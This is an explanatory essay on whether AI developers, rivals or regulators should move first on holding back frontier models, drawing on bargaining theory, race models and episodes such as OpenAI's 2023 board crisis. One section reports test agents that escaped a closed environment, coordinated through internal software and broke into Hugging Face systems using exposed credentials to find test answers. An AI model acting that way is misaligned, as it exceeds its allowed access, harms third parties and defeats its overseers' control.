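# Internal restraint and outside guarantees: who should move first when an AI developer holds back a model

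## What does it mean to ask who should move first?

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. In 2026 these companies included OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind. Such a company sometimes has a model that it could put to use but that some of its staff think it should hold back. Restraint means holding back or delaying a model's training, internal use or release for the sake of safety. A company that does this loses revenue and may also fall behind, because a rival with a similar model can go ahead in the meantime.

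People who favour restraint therefore often want an outside guarantee in exchange, meaning an assurance from rivals, a government or another third party that somebody will match the restraint, protect it or compensate for it. But those who could give the guarantee often want to see restraint first. The cautious staff end up waiting for the government and the competitor, who are waiting for them, and the developer releases the model on schedule. Asking who should move first means asking which of them should give way, and on what terms.

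A promise to act should not be counted as a move. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, pointed out that this was a large offer from a market leader, because it meant halting work on its most lucrative products. But the offer was one of conditional restraint, which takes effect only if specified other developers also restrain themselves, so by itself it slowed nothing. Unilateral restraint is restraint that a company undertakes whatever the others do. Likewise, a government that welcomes the idea of rules has not yet bound anyone.

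### Where a developer can hold back

A large model begins with pretraining, in which it acquires its basic abilities from an enormous body of data. This is the most expensive and time-consuming stage, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Reinforcement learning usually comes next, and in it the model works by trial and error and receives rewards for passing tests. The developer also evaluates what the model can do. OpenAI runs some of these evaluations with the usual safeguards switched off, to learn the model's full capabilities before designing the protections for a public release. The company's own staff may already be using the model by then. The developer may later release it to a few chosen customers or to everybody. Deployment covers all of these uses, including use inside the company.

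The earliest a developer can hold back a model is before training starts. Anthropic did this in November 2026, when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. At this stage there is no new model for anyone to steal or misuse, but the delay also pushes back everything that would have followed.

Once the model exists, the company can restrict its internal use. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to stop releasing their best models and reserve them for internal use, according to Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which draws on more than two dozen sources. Some of these employees would also stop training new models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and there are at least two reasons to agree. A model can do damage while its developer is still testing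 it, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Developers also use their models to build the next ones. In June, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, a figure repeated in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company that withholds a model from customers but uses it to help build a successor gives up income but perhaps not much speed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has therefore proposed that companies assess the risks before training and internal use as well as before commercial release, according to UA.News.

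Limited release lets a developer sell a model to some customers, or sell a restricted version of it, while withholding the rest. Fortune (2026) described two cases from that summer in which the United States government was involved. OpenAI had to delay the general launch of GPT-5.6 and offer it in tiers with limited access, because officials judged that its capabilities resembled those that had led to earlier restrictions on Anthropic. Export controls had stopped all access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks. So a government can also make the decision to hold back a model, either before or after its release.

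Public release is the last of these points and the easiest for an outsider to observe. It may also be where some executives are most willing to make concessions. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, said in September 2026 that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from public deployment. An executive who favours slowing down can therefore mean slowing research or only delaying release.

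### Developers A and B

In an imagined case, Developer A has trained a powerful model and plans to release it. Inside A there is a faction, meaning a group that wants more caution than the company's present course and has some means of pressing for it. The faction can delay the release by three months. Developer B is close behind with its own model, and a regulator has the power to bind both companies. Before delaying the release, the faction wants the regulator to bind B. The regulator and B want A to hold back first.

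The developers can reach a deadlock even if none of them is wicked or foolish. If A waits and B does not, B takes the customers, and the public may get a similarly powerful model not much later than it would have got A's. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a three-month delay could use up A's whole lead.

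To the regulator, the leading company seems to be asking the state to hold back the company behind it. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, reacted in much this way when Amodei proposed legislation in November 2026. He called the plan "regulatory capture" because large companies could absorb the fixed costs and small ones could not. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports the exchange. B worries instead that it might accept a limit, only for A's executives to overrule their own faction and release the model.

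The case is simpler than the real world in two ways. It has no Chinese developer, although fear of losing the lead to China is one of the main American objections to slowing down alone. It also gives the regulator a clear power to bind both companies, whereas calls for a slowdown had produced no new law by the end of November 2026. The case leaves open whether the faction is right about the danger. The faction's members think it is, but the regulator and B must judge the request without having seen the model or the test results.

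### Three assurances a faction may want

A's faction may be worried about its rivals, its own management or the law, and easing one of these worries does not necessarily ease the others.

The assurance people discuss most is that rivals will match the restraint. In late July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to support an international effort to make a deliberate slowdown possible. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the text. Axios reported that the signatories said "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. They did not ask their own companies to delay first, so they sided with A's faction in the imagined case on the order of moves.

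To match A's restraint, B has to hold back at a comparable point in the process and for a comparable time. If B postpones its public release by three months but uses the model during those months to build a better one, A's faction has gained something, though probably less than it wanted.

A faction may also want to know that its own company will not overrule it by releasing the model anyway, or punish it by dismissing its members or keeping them out of the next decision. Employees with direct knowledge of the unreleased models told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. But these are the companies' own descriptions of what they would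 do, which will not satisfy a faction that distrusts its management.

It is not always clear who would overrule the cautious side. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped shape the wording of the employees' letter, and Amodei has called for a slowdown more loudly than most of his staff could. When the chief executive is on the cautious side, the people who might overrule it are directors and investors. Anthropic gained many more investors on 19 November 2026, when it went public and raised about $81 billion.

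The remaining assurance is that the authorities will not penalise companies for cooperating. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. A pause that competitors arrange among themselves is, in form, an agreement to limit output, and American courts usually condemn such agreements without considering the justification. Felstead argued that even though a court might not treat a safety pause this way, the prospect of years of litigation, with triple damages and separate suits by the states, could still put a company's lawyers off. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had already suggested that fear of such litigation may also deter joint safety testing and information sharing.

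This worry gained weight in September 2026, when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they built the complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The allegation doesn't prove that anyone broke the law, but it shows companies' lawyers how plaintiffs can use public statements against them. AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

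These assurances affect one another. Felstead noted that a company that pauses on its own runs little antitrust risk because it has made no agreement with anyone. The risk arises when A obtains a promise from B. So if A's faction seeks an assurance about B directly from B, it will also need one from the authorities. A regulator's order avoids this problem because companies that obey a binding legal duty are not conspiring. An order covering both companies would bind A's executives as well as B's. The faction in the imagined case therefore has good reason to ask the regulator to act, even though it cannot make the regulator do so.

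### Why the question became practical in 2026

For some years the question of who should move first was mostly theoretical. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Asking which rival should slow down first has little point while they all refuse to slow down on any terms.

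Then, in July 2026, an accident happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, programs that take many steps towards a goal by themselves, in a closed environment designed to keep them off the open internet. By OpenAI's account, the agents began leaving one another messages through a piece of internal software, and from 8 July they exploited a flaw in that software to get out. They found exposed login credentials belonging to users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its systems. They did this without being asked, because they were trying to solve the test and had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions.

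Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and had already reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its staff reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to the intrusion a day later and said so publicly on 21 July.

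An internal research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release did most of this. A delay in public release, like the one the faction won in the imagined case, would have prevented none of it, but restraint during internal testing might have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the preceding weeks. The company conceded that, with hindsight, some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

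Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, granted that the incident did little economic damage but argued that a more capable swarm of agents, no better behaved, could have been catastrophic. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet, though he gave no calculation to support this. He called for pacing, which means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. He gave two reasons, the danger from such swarms and the fact that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors. His plan had three steps, starting with outside evaluators and ending with global coordination.

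Altman agreed within hours and Musk backed the call, but their agreement was looser than the headlines suggested. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* quotes Altman as writing that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Musk did not expect research to slow at all. The article also quotes Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, who said that a slowdown was possible in theory but that the international cooperation it required was "highly unrealistic".

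Still, someone in A's faction could no longer assume, as they could before September, that B's chief executive would reject any slowdown. The heads of several rival companies had now said publicly that they wanted one, which left open who would move first and on what terms. On 3 December, White House officials met six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord in September, and the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

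## Why can parties that all prefer restraint fail to reach it?

Rival companies may fail to agree on slower progress even if their leaders all want it. Political scientists have a similar puzzle about war. War destroys lives and property, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both governments would prefer, yet wars still happen. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that rational governments miss such settlements for two main reasons. The first is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reason to bluff. The second is a commitment problem, in which a deal that all sides prefer fails because one of them will later have reason to break its promise and nothing will stop it.

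Fearon's simplest example of a commitment problem has two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but each would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise to leave the other alone. Expecting to meet again doesn't make the promise believable, because a dead man cannot retaliate. Developers usually have less to lose, since a company that loses three months of sales can still compete in the fourth. The comparison fits better if Developer A believes that B, once ahead, would use its model to build a still better one and that A would never catch up.

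Some prizes also look impossible to share, since only one developer can be first to release a given capability. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that even then a bargain exists. The rivals could draw lots, with odds that match each side's chance of winning a fight, and avoid the losses of fighting. A and B could toss a coin for who releases first and then both take their time over safety tests, but the loser of the toss would have reason to release anyway.

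### A lead that shrinks while A waits

Before the First World War, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise not to use its future strength to press for more in the Balkans, so that Germany and Austria would have no reason to attack while Russia was still weak. Fearon thought such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth making. Once Russia was stronger, it would have pressed harder, whatever its leaders had intended. In his account, a declining power may start a war even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it wants to avoid the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger.

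Developer A is in a similar position if its lead shrinks while it waits. Suppose that A holds back its model for three months, and B promises in return to run the same safety tests on its own model, however long they take. When the three months are over, B has a model about as good as A's. B would now have to give up a chance to take the lead to keep its promise, and A no longer has a lead to use against B. Even if B was sincere when it made the promise, A can foresee that B will be tempted to break it, so A releases its model now instead of waiting.

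Powell worked out how large the shift in power has to be before a bargain fails. To apply his condition to A and B, suppose the whole market is worth 1 and a rush would destroy a fifth of it through accidents and public backlash. Suppose also that A has a 70% chance of winning the remaining 0.8 if it rushes today, but only a 40% chance in a later rush. Rushing today is then worth 0.56 to A. If A waits, B can get 60% of 0.8, or 0.48, by rushing, so B would not keep any promise that left it with less. A can therefore count on at most 0.52 after waiting, so it rushes, even though the two developers together lose 0.2. If waiting cut A's chance only to 50%, B could secure just 0.40 by rushing, A could count on as much as 0.60, and a deal would be possible.

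In general, for parties who care mostly about the long run, the bargain fails when the shift in the chance of winning, multiplied by the share of the prize that survives a fight, exceeds the share that the fight destroys. A short pause shifts less power than a long one, so it should be easier to agree on, which is one reason to consider exchanging restraint in stages. The destroyed share includes only the damage that the developers themselves expect to suffer, so if rushing mostly endangers the public, they have less to gain from a deal and it fails more easily.

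Powell assumed that a party can use its power today to lock in a share of the benefits, which may fit war better than AI development. A government that conquers a province can hold it, but a developer that releases first may keep its customers only until somebody offers them a better model. If so, A gains less by rushing than in the example. How much less depends on whether a lead in AI compounds, which people inside the companies disagree about.

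If A and B are in the same country, a court could enforce a contract between them, whereas governments have no authority above them to enforce theirs. But because of the antitrust risk that Felstead described, the authority that could hold B to its promise may instead punish both companies for making the deal.

Powell also showed that conflict within one party can prevent a deal. In his model, the group that governs a country may choose war if victory would improve its chances of staying in power. It would rather have a large share of what remains after a war than a small share of what peace would preserve. Its domestic opponents would gain by promising it that larger share in peacetime, but they cannot commit to keeping the promise once they take power. A's management could be in the same position. If delaying a release would weaken the executives who favour speed, they may oppose the delay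 even when the company as a whole would benefit.

### Developers who cannot see each other's motives

So far A has known exactly what B wants. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, studied what happens when the parties are unsure of each other's motives. A trustworthy party wants to cooperate as long as the other does, while an untrustworthy one would rather take advantage of the other's cooperation. Two trustworthy parties may both refuse to cooperate because each fears the other is untrustworthy.

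Kydd's main result is that the parties can reassure each other if trustworthy ones will take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. One reason to expect this is that both types lose equally when the other side cheats them, but only the untrustworthy type gives up a gain by not cheating. B could therefore make a concession that is too large for a company that intends to cheat, but small enough that a trustworthy company would be willing to make it. In theory, such a concession exists however low trust is at the start.

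Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's theory with 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. The experimenters gave each player either cooperative or exploitative incentives and told them only how likely their partner was to have cooperative ones. Each pair played two rounds, with stakes in the first ranging from a fifth to twice those in the second. Pairs in which both players had cooperative incentives cooperated most in the second round when the first had medium stakes, as the theory predicts.

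When students in a laboratory began with low trust, believing there was only a one-in-three chance that their partner was cooperative, pairs who were both cooperative still failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time, even with medium stakes. The theory predicts much better results. Executives have more time and better advice than the students, but they also have much more to lose, so it is hard to say whether they would do better. Either way, two developers who are both willing to slow down should not expect to discover this easily.

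### Two games for A and B

Two simple games illustrate the difference between mistrust and temptation. In each, A and B choose whether to restrain themselves or rush, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers show how good each outcome is for A, all things considered, and B's are the same with the roles swapped.

| Outcome | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 |
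| A rushes alone | 3 | 5 |
| Both rush | 2 | 2 |
| A restrains alone | 0 | 0 |

In both the assurance game (also called the stag hunt) and the prisoner's dilemma, two developers, A and B, do better if both hold back than if both rush. The games differ only in what a developer gets by rushing alone. If B holds back, A prefers to hold back too in the assurance game but prefers to rush in the prisoner's dilemma.

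In the assurance game, A's best choice depends on *q*, the probability that B restrains itself. A's expected payoff is 4*q* if it restrains itself and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* + 2, if it rushes. Restraint is better when 4*q* is greater than *q* + 2, which means *q* must exceed 2/3. A can prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome and still rush if it thinks B is only 60% likely to restrain itself.

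Now suppose that somebody compensates a developer that restrains alone, perhaps with a government contract, so that it gets 1 instead of 0. With this guarantee, A's expected payoff from restraint becomes 3*q* + 1, and the threshold falls to 1/2. At 60% A would now hold back, even though its opinion of B has not changed.

In the prisoner's dilemma, rushing brings A 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 3*q* + 2. Restraint would be better only if *q* exceeded 2, which is impossible for a probability. The compensation that worked in the assurance game doesn't help either, because it brings the payoff from restraint to 3*q* + 1, which is always less than 3*q* + 2. A penalty can help. If a lone rusher expects to lose 3, its payoff falls from 5 to 2, so rushing brings A 2 whatever B does, and restraint is better once *q* exceeds 1/2. The expected penalty is the loss multiplied by the chance of suffering it, so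 it depends on how likely somebody is to detect the rush.

The penalty turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which A still needs to trust B. If A is sure that B will rush, A will rush too, because rushing brings it 2 and restraint brings 0. A regulator could instead impose an expected loss of 3 on every developer that rushes, whether alone or not. Rushing would then bring A 2 if B held back and −1 if B rushed, while restraint would bring it 4 and 0, so A would hold back whatever it expected B to do.

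Good information can solve the assurance game, because if A learns for certain that B will hold back, A holds back too. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would respond to the same news by rushing, which would bring it 5, so the payoffs themselves have to change. More knowledge can even lead to a fight, as in Powell's reading of the 1930s. Britain was at first unsure how much Hitler wanted and made concessions to satisfy him. As it learned more, it grew surer that it faced an opponent it would rather fight than accommodate.

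Fearon thought that two parties could easily solve an assurance problem by talking, if coordination were really the only difficulty. There is some reason for caution, because even in the assurance game, a B that intends to rush gets 3 if A holds back and only 2 if A rushes. B therefore has reason to promise restraint whether or not it means it. A public statement that B would like to slow down is some evidence, but A needs evidence that would be harder for an insincere B to produce.

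### Which game are developers in?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race between two economies as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side's payoff is its own capability minus the other's, which is multiplied by a positive number representing the strength of the rivalry. A side that pauses for safety while its opponent races therefore ends up worse off. But the formula has no term for a disaster that would hurt both sides, so it leaves out the main reason for pausing. The paper justifies this on the grounds that the risk of defeat is immediate, while the risk of losing control of AI lies in the future. Some governments may well think this way, though perhaps fewer do since the accident of July 2026.

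On the other side, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports arguments by Katzke and Futerman, and by Young, that the race is a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the assurance game. They argue that racing increases the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of AI, so mutual restraint is in each state's interest.

Much of this dispute is about how large the danger is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates how the game changes with the risk of disaster. Two developers who always act safely get 59 each, and two who never do get 68 each. If only one acts safely, it gets 5.4 and its unsafe rival gets 121.6. An unsafe developer keeps its winnings only if it escapes disaster. When the risk of disaster is below about 51.5%, acting unsafely is better whatever the rival does. Between 51.5% and 92.1%, each developer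 does best by copying the other, as in the assurance game. Above 92.1%, acting safely is better whatever the rival does.

These percentages depend on made-up payoffs and are not estimates of how dangerous AI has to be. The calculation also assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. But it shows that two executives with the same commercial interests can be in different games. If one puts the risk at 30% and the other at 60%, the first will want to rush even when sure that the other will hold back, while the second will want to hold back if sure that the first will too.

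Models in which all firms would suffer from the same disaster give similar results. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, while the level of capability that society can safely handle rises at a steady rate. The firms race if the risk of disaster is low, but cannot keep racing for ever if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Faster safety progress does not by itself eliminate the racing outcome, even if it nearly matches the firms' top speed. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the risk is high relative to profits, firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they cannot properly observe one another, they end up in a war of attrition much like the deadlock between A and B, with each holding out in the hope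 that the other will stop first.

A developer's willingness to hold back also depends on its place in the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* distinguishes a leader, which may be able to pause from a position of strength, from a laggard that is tempted to cut corners to catch up. Participants in the *Falling Behind* experiment chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. A could therefore be in an assurance game while B is in a prisoner's dilemma, and evidence of A's good intentions would not be enough to make B hold back. But a leader that is only a few months ahead may not feel strong enough to pause.

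The reason may also differ between activities. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classes races for greater capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. This seems plausible for developers. A and B might each be glad to run stricter tests before internal use if the other did, but each might want to continue training while the other stopped.

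Developers' own accounts can't settle whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma gains if its rivals believe it is in an assurance game and are therefore more likely to hold back. The statements that Amodei, Altman and Musk made in September 2026 fit an assurance game, but they also fit a prisoner's dilemma in which developers lose little by saying they favor restraint. An outsider who cannot tell which game the developers are in has reason to prefer guarantees that would work in either. Such guarantees would have to change what a developer gains by rushing as well as inform it of what the others intend.

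### When knowing more about a rival adds to the danger

A and B could be less safe if they knew how far each had got. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found this in *Racing to the Precipice*, using a model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Chance sets each team's capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

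The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, and if the AI doesn't, there is a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's enmity toward its rivals, which ranges from 0 to 1. With an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs.

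They solved the model for teams that know no one's capability, only their own, or everyone's. The chances of disaster below come from putting sample numbers into their formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

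Less enmity between teams makes the race safer. So does a larger µ, which means capability counts for more in deciding who wins, because a team then gains relatively little by skimping on safety. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. But when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal, extra teams can reduce the risk, because the weak teams are then the ones that take chances, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field.

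Ignorance is the safest condition in every case. When everybody knows everything, the leading team can work out how much safety it can choose and still win, which is its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If A leads B by 0.3 and their enmity is 1, A chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. With a lead of 1, it could have been completely safe. So learning about B reassures A only when B is far behind, and frontier developers are seldom far apart. More information does not always increase the danger, however. As the last row of the table shows, when both µ and enmity are low, it can be safer for everyone to know everything than for each team to know only its own position.

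The model leaves out much of what matters to a faction that wants to bargain. The teams choose once, at the same time, and cannot make promises, watch one another or react. Only the winner's finished AI can cause a disaster, so the model excludes accidents during testing like the one at OpenAI. It also gives all teams the same enmity and, for convenience, assumes an even spread of capabilities. In 2013 it was reasonable to suppose that teams did not know their own capability, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build, but this is less reasonable for developers that constantly test their models. Armstrong and colleagues noted that agreements could move the teams away from the dangerous equilibrium, and that secrecy, which their result seems to support, can make trust harder to build.

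When firms can react to each other over time, secrecy looks worse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes Fudenberg and Koh as finding that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. The two findings are compatible, since a racing firm may cut corners when it sees a rival close behind, while a firm that has agreed to slow down needs a way to tell whether the other has too. A's faction would want to know that B has stopped, but it might prefer that A's management not learn how close B had come.

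## Can a faction inside a company deliver the restraint it offers?

Developer A can break a promise of restraint even if the people who made it meant it and still want to keep it. Suppose A's head of safety tells B that A will delay its release by three months. The chief executive may overrule her, investors may press the directors to replace a cautious chief executive, or the engineers may leave for a company that isn't waiting. B has to work out who inside A could undo the promise before relying on it.

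Governments have the same problem when they negotiate treaties. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described this as a two-level game, in which a leader negotiates with foreign governments at one table and with legislators, ministries and interest groups at another. He called the decision at the home table ratification, even if nobody formally votes. For example, ratification fails if trade unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that their government has agreed with its lenders. A side's win-set is all the deals that the people at home would accept, and two sides can agree only on a deal in both win-sets.

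Putnam also distinguished two ways of breaking a promise. In voluntary defection, a party breaks its word because it gains by doing so, as B might once it has caught up with A. In involuntary defection, the negotiator would keep the promise but cannot get it accepted at home. Between 1985 and 1987, German officials feared that the Reagan administration could not keep any promise to cut the American budget deficit, however sincere the president was. A faction is usually in a weaker position than Reagan was, because it doesn't lead the organisation it makes promises for.

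### Bargaining with a divided company

Internal resistance can help a company's negotiator. Suppose B will run stricter tests if A delays by at least one month, and A's directors would accept a delay of up to three. B will push for three. If the directors would instead accept at most two months, A's negotiator can truthfully say that they would reject a longer delay, and A gets a better deal. But if they would accept at most two weeks, no deal is possible.

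A's faction can use the same argument on the regulator, saying that the directors will agree to a delay only if the regulator also binds B. This may well be true, but the faction would gain by saying it even if it were false, and the regulator cannot easily check. If A later releases the model early, its chief executive can blame the directors for a decision he wanted all along.

A divided company can also be easier to make a deal with than a united one. In an example adapted from Putnam, people with 45% of the influence inside A would accept a later release but not limits on internal use. Another 45% would accept limits on internal use but not a later release, and the remaining 10% would accept either. Each measure then has 55% support against doing nothing, so B can ask for whichever it values more. If 90% would instead accept only a later release, B could not get limits on internal use.

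The most encouraging precedent for a faction is the Bonn economic summit of 1978. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national product, Japan to pursue faster growth, and the United States to free domestic oil prices. A minority in each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but was too weak to win alone. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, privately favoured the stimulus but pretended to be reluctant. American negotiators sometimes invited their foreign counterparts to press Washington harder on oil imports. Putnam concluded that the factions would probably have lost without this outside pressure, which would itself have failed without their support.

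Germany and Japan enacted their parts of the Bonn deal more than six months before President Carter acted on oil prices. He still kept his promise, because breaking it would have done serious political damage. But the factions at Bonn included senior officials, and in Germany the head of government himself, so they had more power than a group of worried researchers has inside a company.

### Five days in November 2023

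On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 750 employees, nearly the whole staff, signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, an automatically updated news summary. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had offered them jobs. By 22 November Altman was back in his post, and several of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

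Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, had prepared much of the case against Altman in a 52-page document. He later voted to reinstate Altman, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He testified that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way about the dismissal. According to Fortune (2026), he said he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed.

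A formal veto may have little effect if the staff can leave together. OpenAI's rules gave the decision to the board, but in Putnam's sense the employees also had to ratify it, and they refused. The jobs at Microsoft gave them an outside guarantee, and the directors had nothing comparable. Sutskever testified that the directors briefly discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic that weekend, but that practical obstacles ended the talks. A faction that won a vote to hold back a model could be in the same position if the company's engineers had somewhere else to go.

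However, the episode was a poor test of restraint, because the board was not asking anybody to delay a model. Fortune reports that Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, testified that there was no single cause and cited concerns about his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Sutskever thought the board was inexperienced and rushed the process. A better prepared board that showed the staff alarming test results and asked for a three-month delay might keep more of them on its side. The 2023 crisis shows that employees can defeat a board, but not how often they would do so over safety.

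### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI had made a different kind of internal promise in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. It publicly committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work. The team needed compute, meaning computing power and mostly specialised chips, to run large experiments.

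Half a dozen people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team never got anything close to the promised 20%. Its share of the company's quarterly computing budgets was far below that level, and senior managers routinely rejected its requests for extra capacity between budgets. In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the team, left the company. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

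Most of Kahn's sources thought the shortage worsened after the board crisis, when Sutskever stopped working at the company and the team lost the only person with enough influence to argue for its budget. If they were right, the promise depended on Sutskever's standing with his colleagues. One source said instead that the team had lacked computing power from the start, which would mean OpenAI was failing to keep the promise even while one of the promise's strongest supporters sat on the board.

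OpenAI disbanded the team in the first year, so it is hard to defend the company by saying that the four years had not run out. The company could argue that it had changed its mind about how to make AI safe. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that they wanted to concentrate on testing models under development. A defender could also say that the promise was vague. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether it would get 5% a year, 20% a year, or very little until the final year. But the vagueness is part of the problem, because people outside the company could not measure whether it was keeping its word. They also had no right to demand the computing power, so managers could reconsider the promise at every quarterly budget.

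### Refusing, resigning and speaking out

A faction without a seat on the board can refuse to approve a model. Before releasing GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI gave its staff nine days to test the model's safety, according to Fortune (2024). Testers in that position could say they needed more time. Their objection holds the model back only if the company cannot release it without their approval, and even then management can reassign them and appoint someone more willing to give it. Refusal works best when the testers have skills the company cannot quickly replace, or when outsiders would notice that they had gone.

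Resignation sends a stronger signal because the person gives something up. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said publicly that he had lost trust in its leaders. But resignation also removes a cautious person from the next decision. According to Fortune, around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months by August 2024, and those who remained had fewer allies.

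Some of the people who left, including Leike and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, took their knowledge to a rival, Anthropic. If they made Anthropic's models safer, the public may have gained even though OpenAI's faction lost. But a researcher who leaves A in protest and then helps B build models faster makes A's restraint harder to sustain.

Employees who stay can complain in public, if their contracts let them. In 2024, people leaving OpenAI had to sign agreements that let the company take back their vested shares, which they had already earned, if they criticised it, according to Kahn. Altman said he had not known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never enforced it and was removing it. That year, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from taking their concerns to anyone but the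 companies. Six of them stayed anonymous, according to The Hill.

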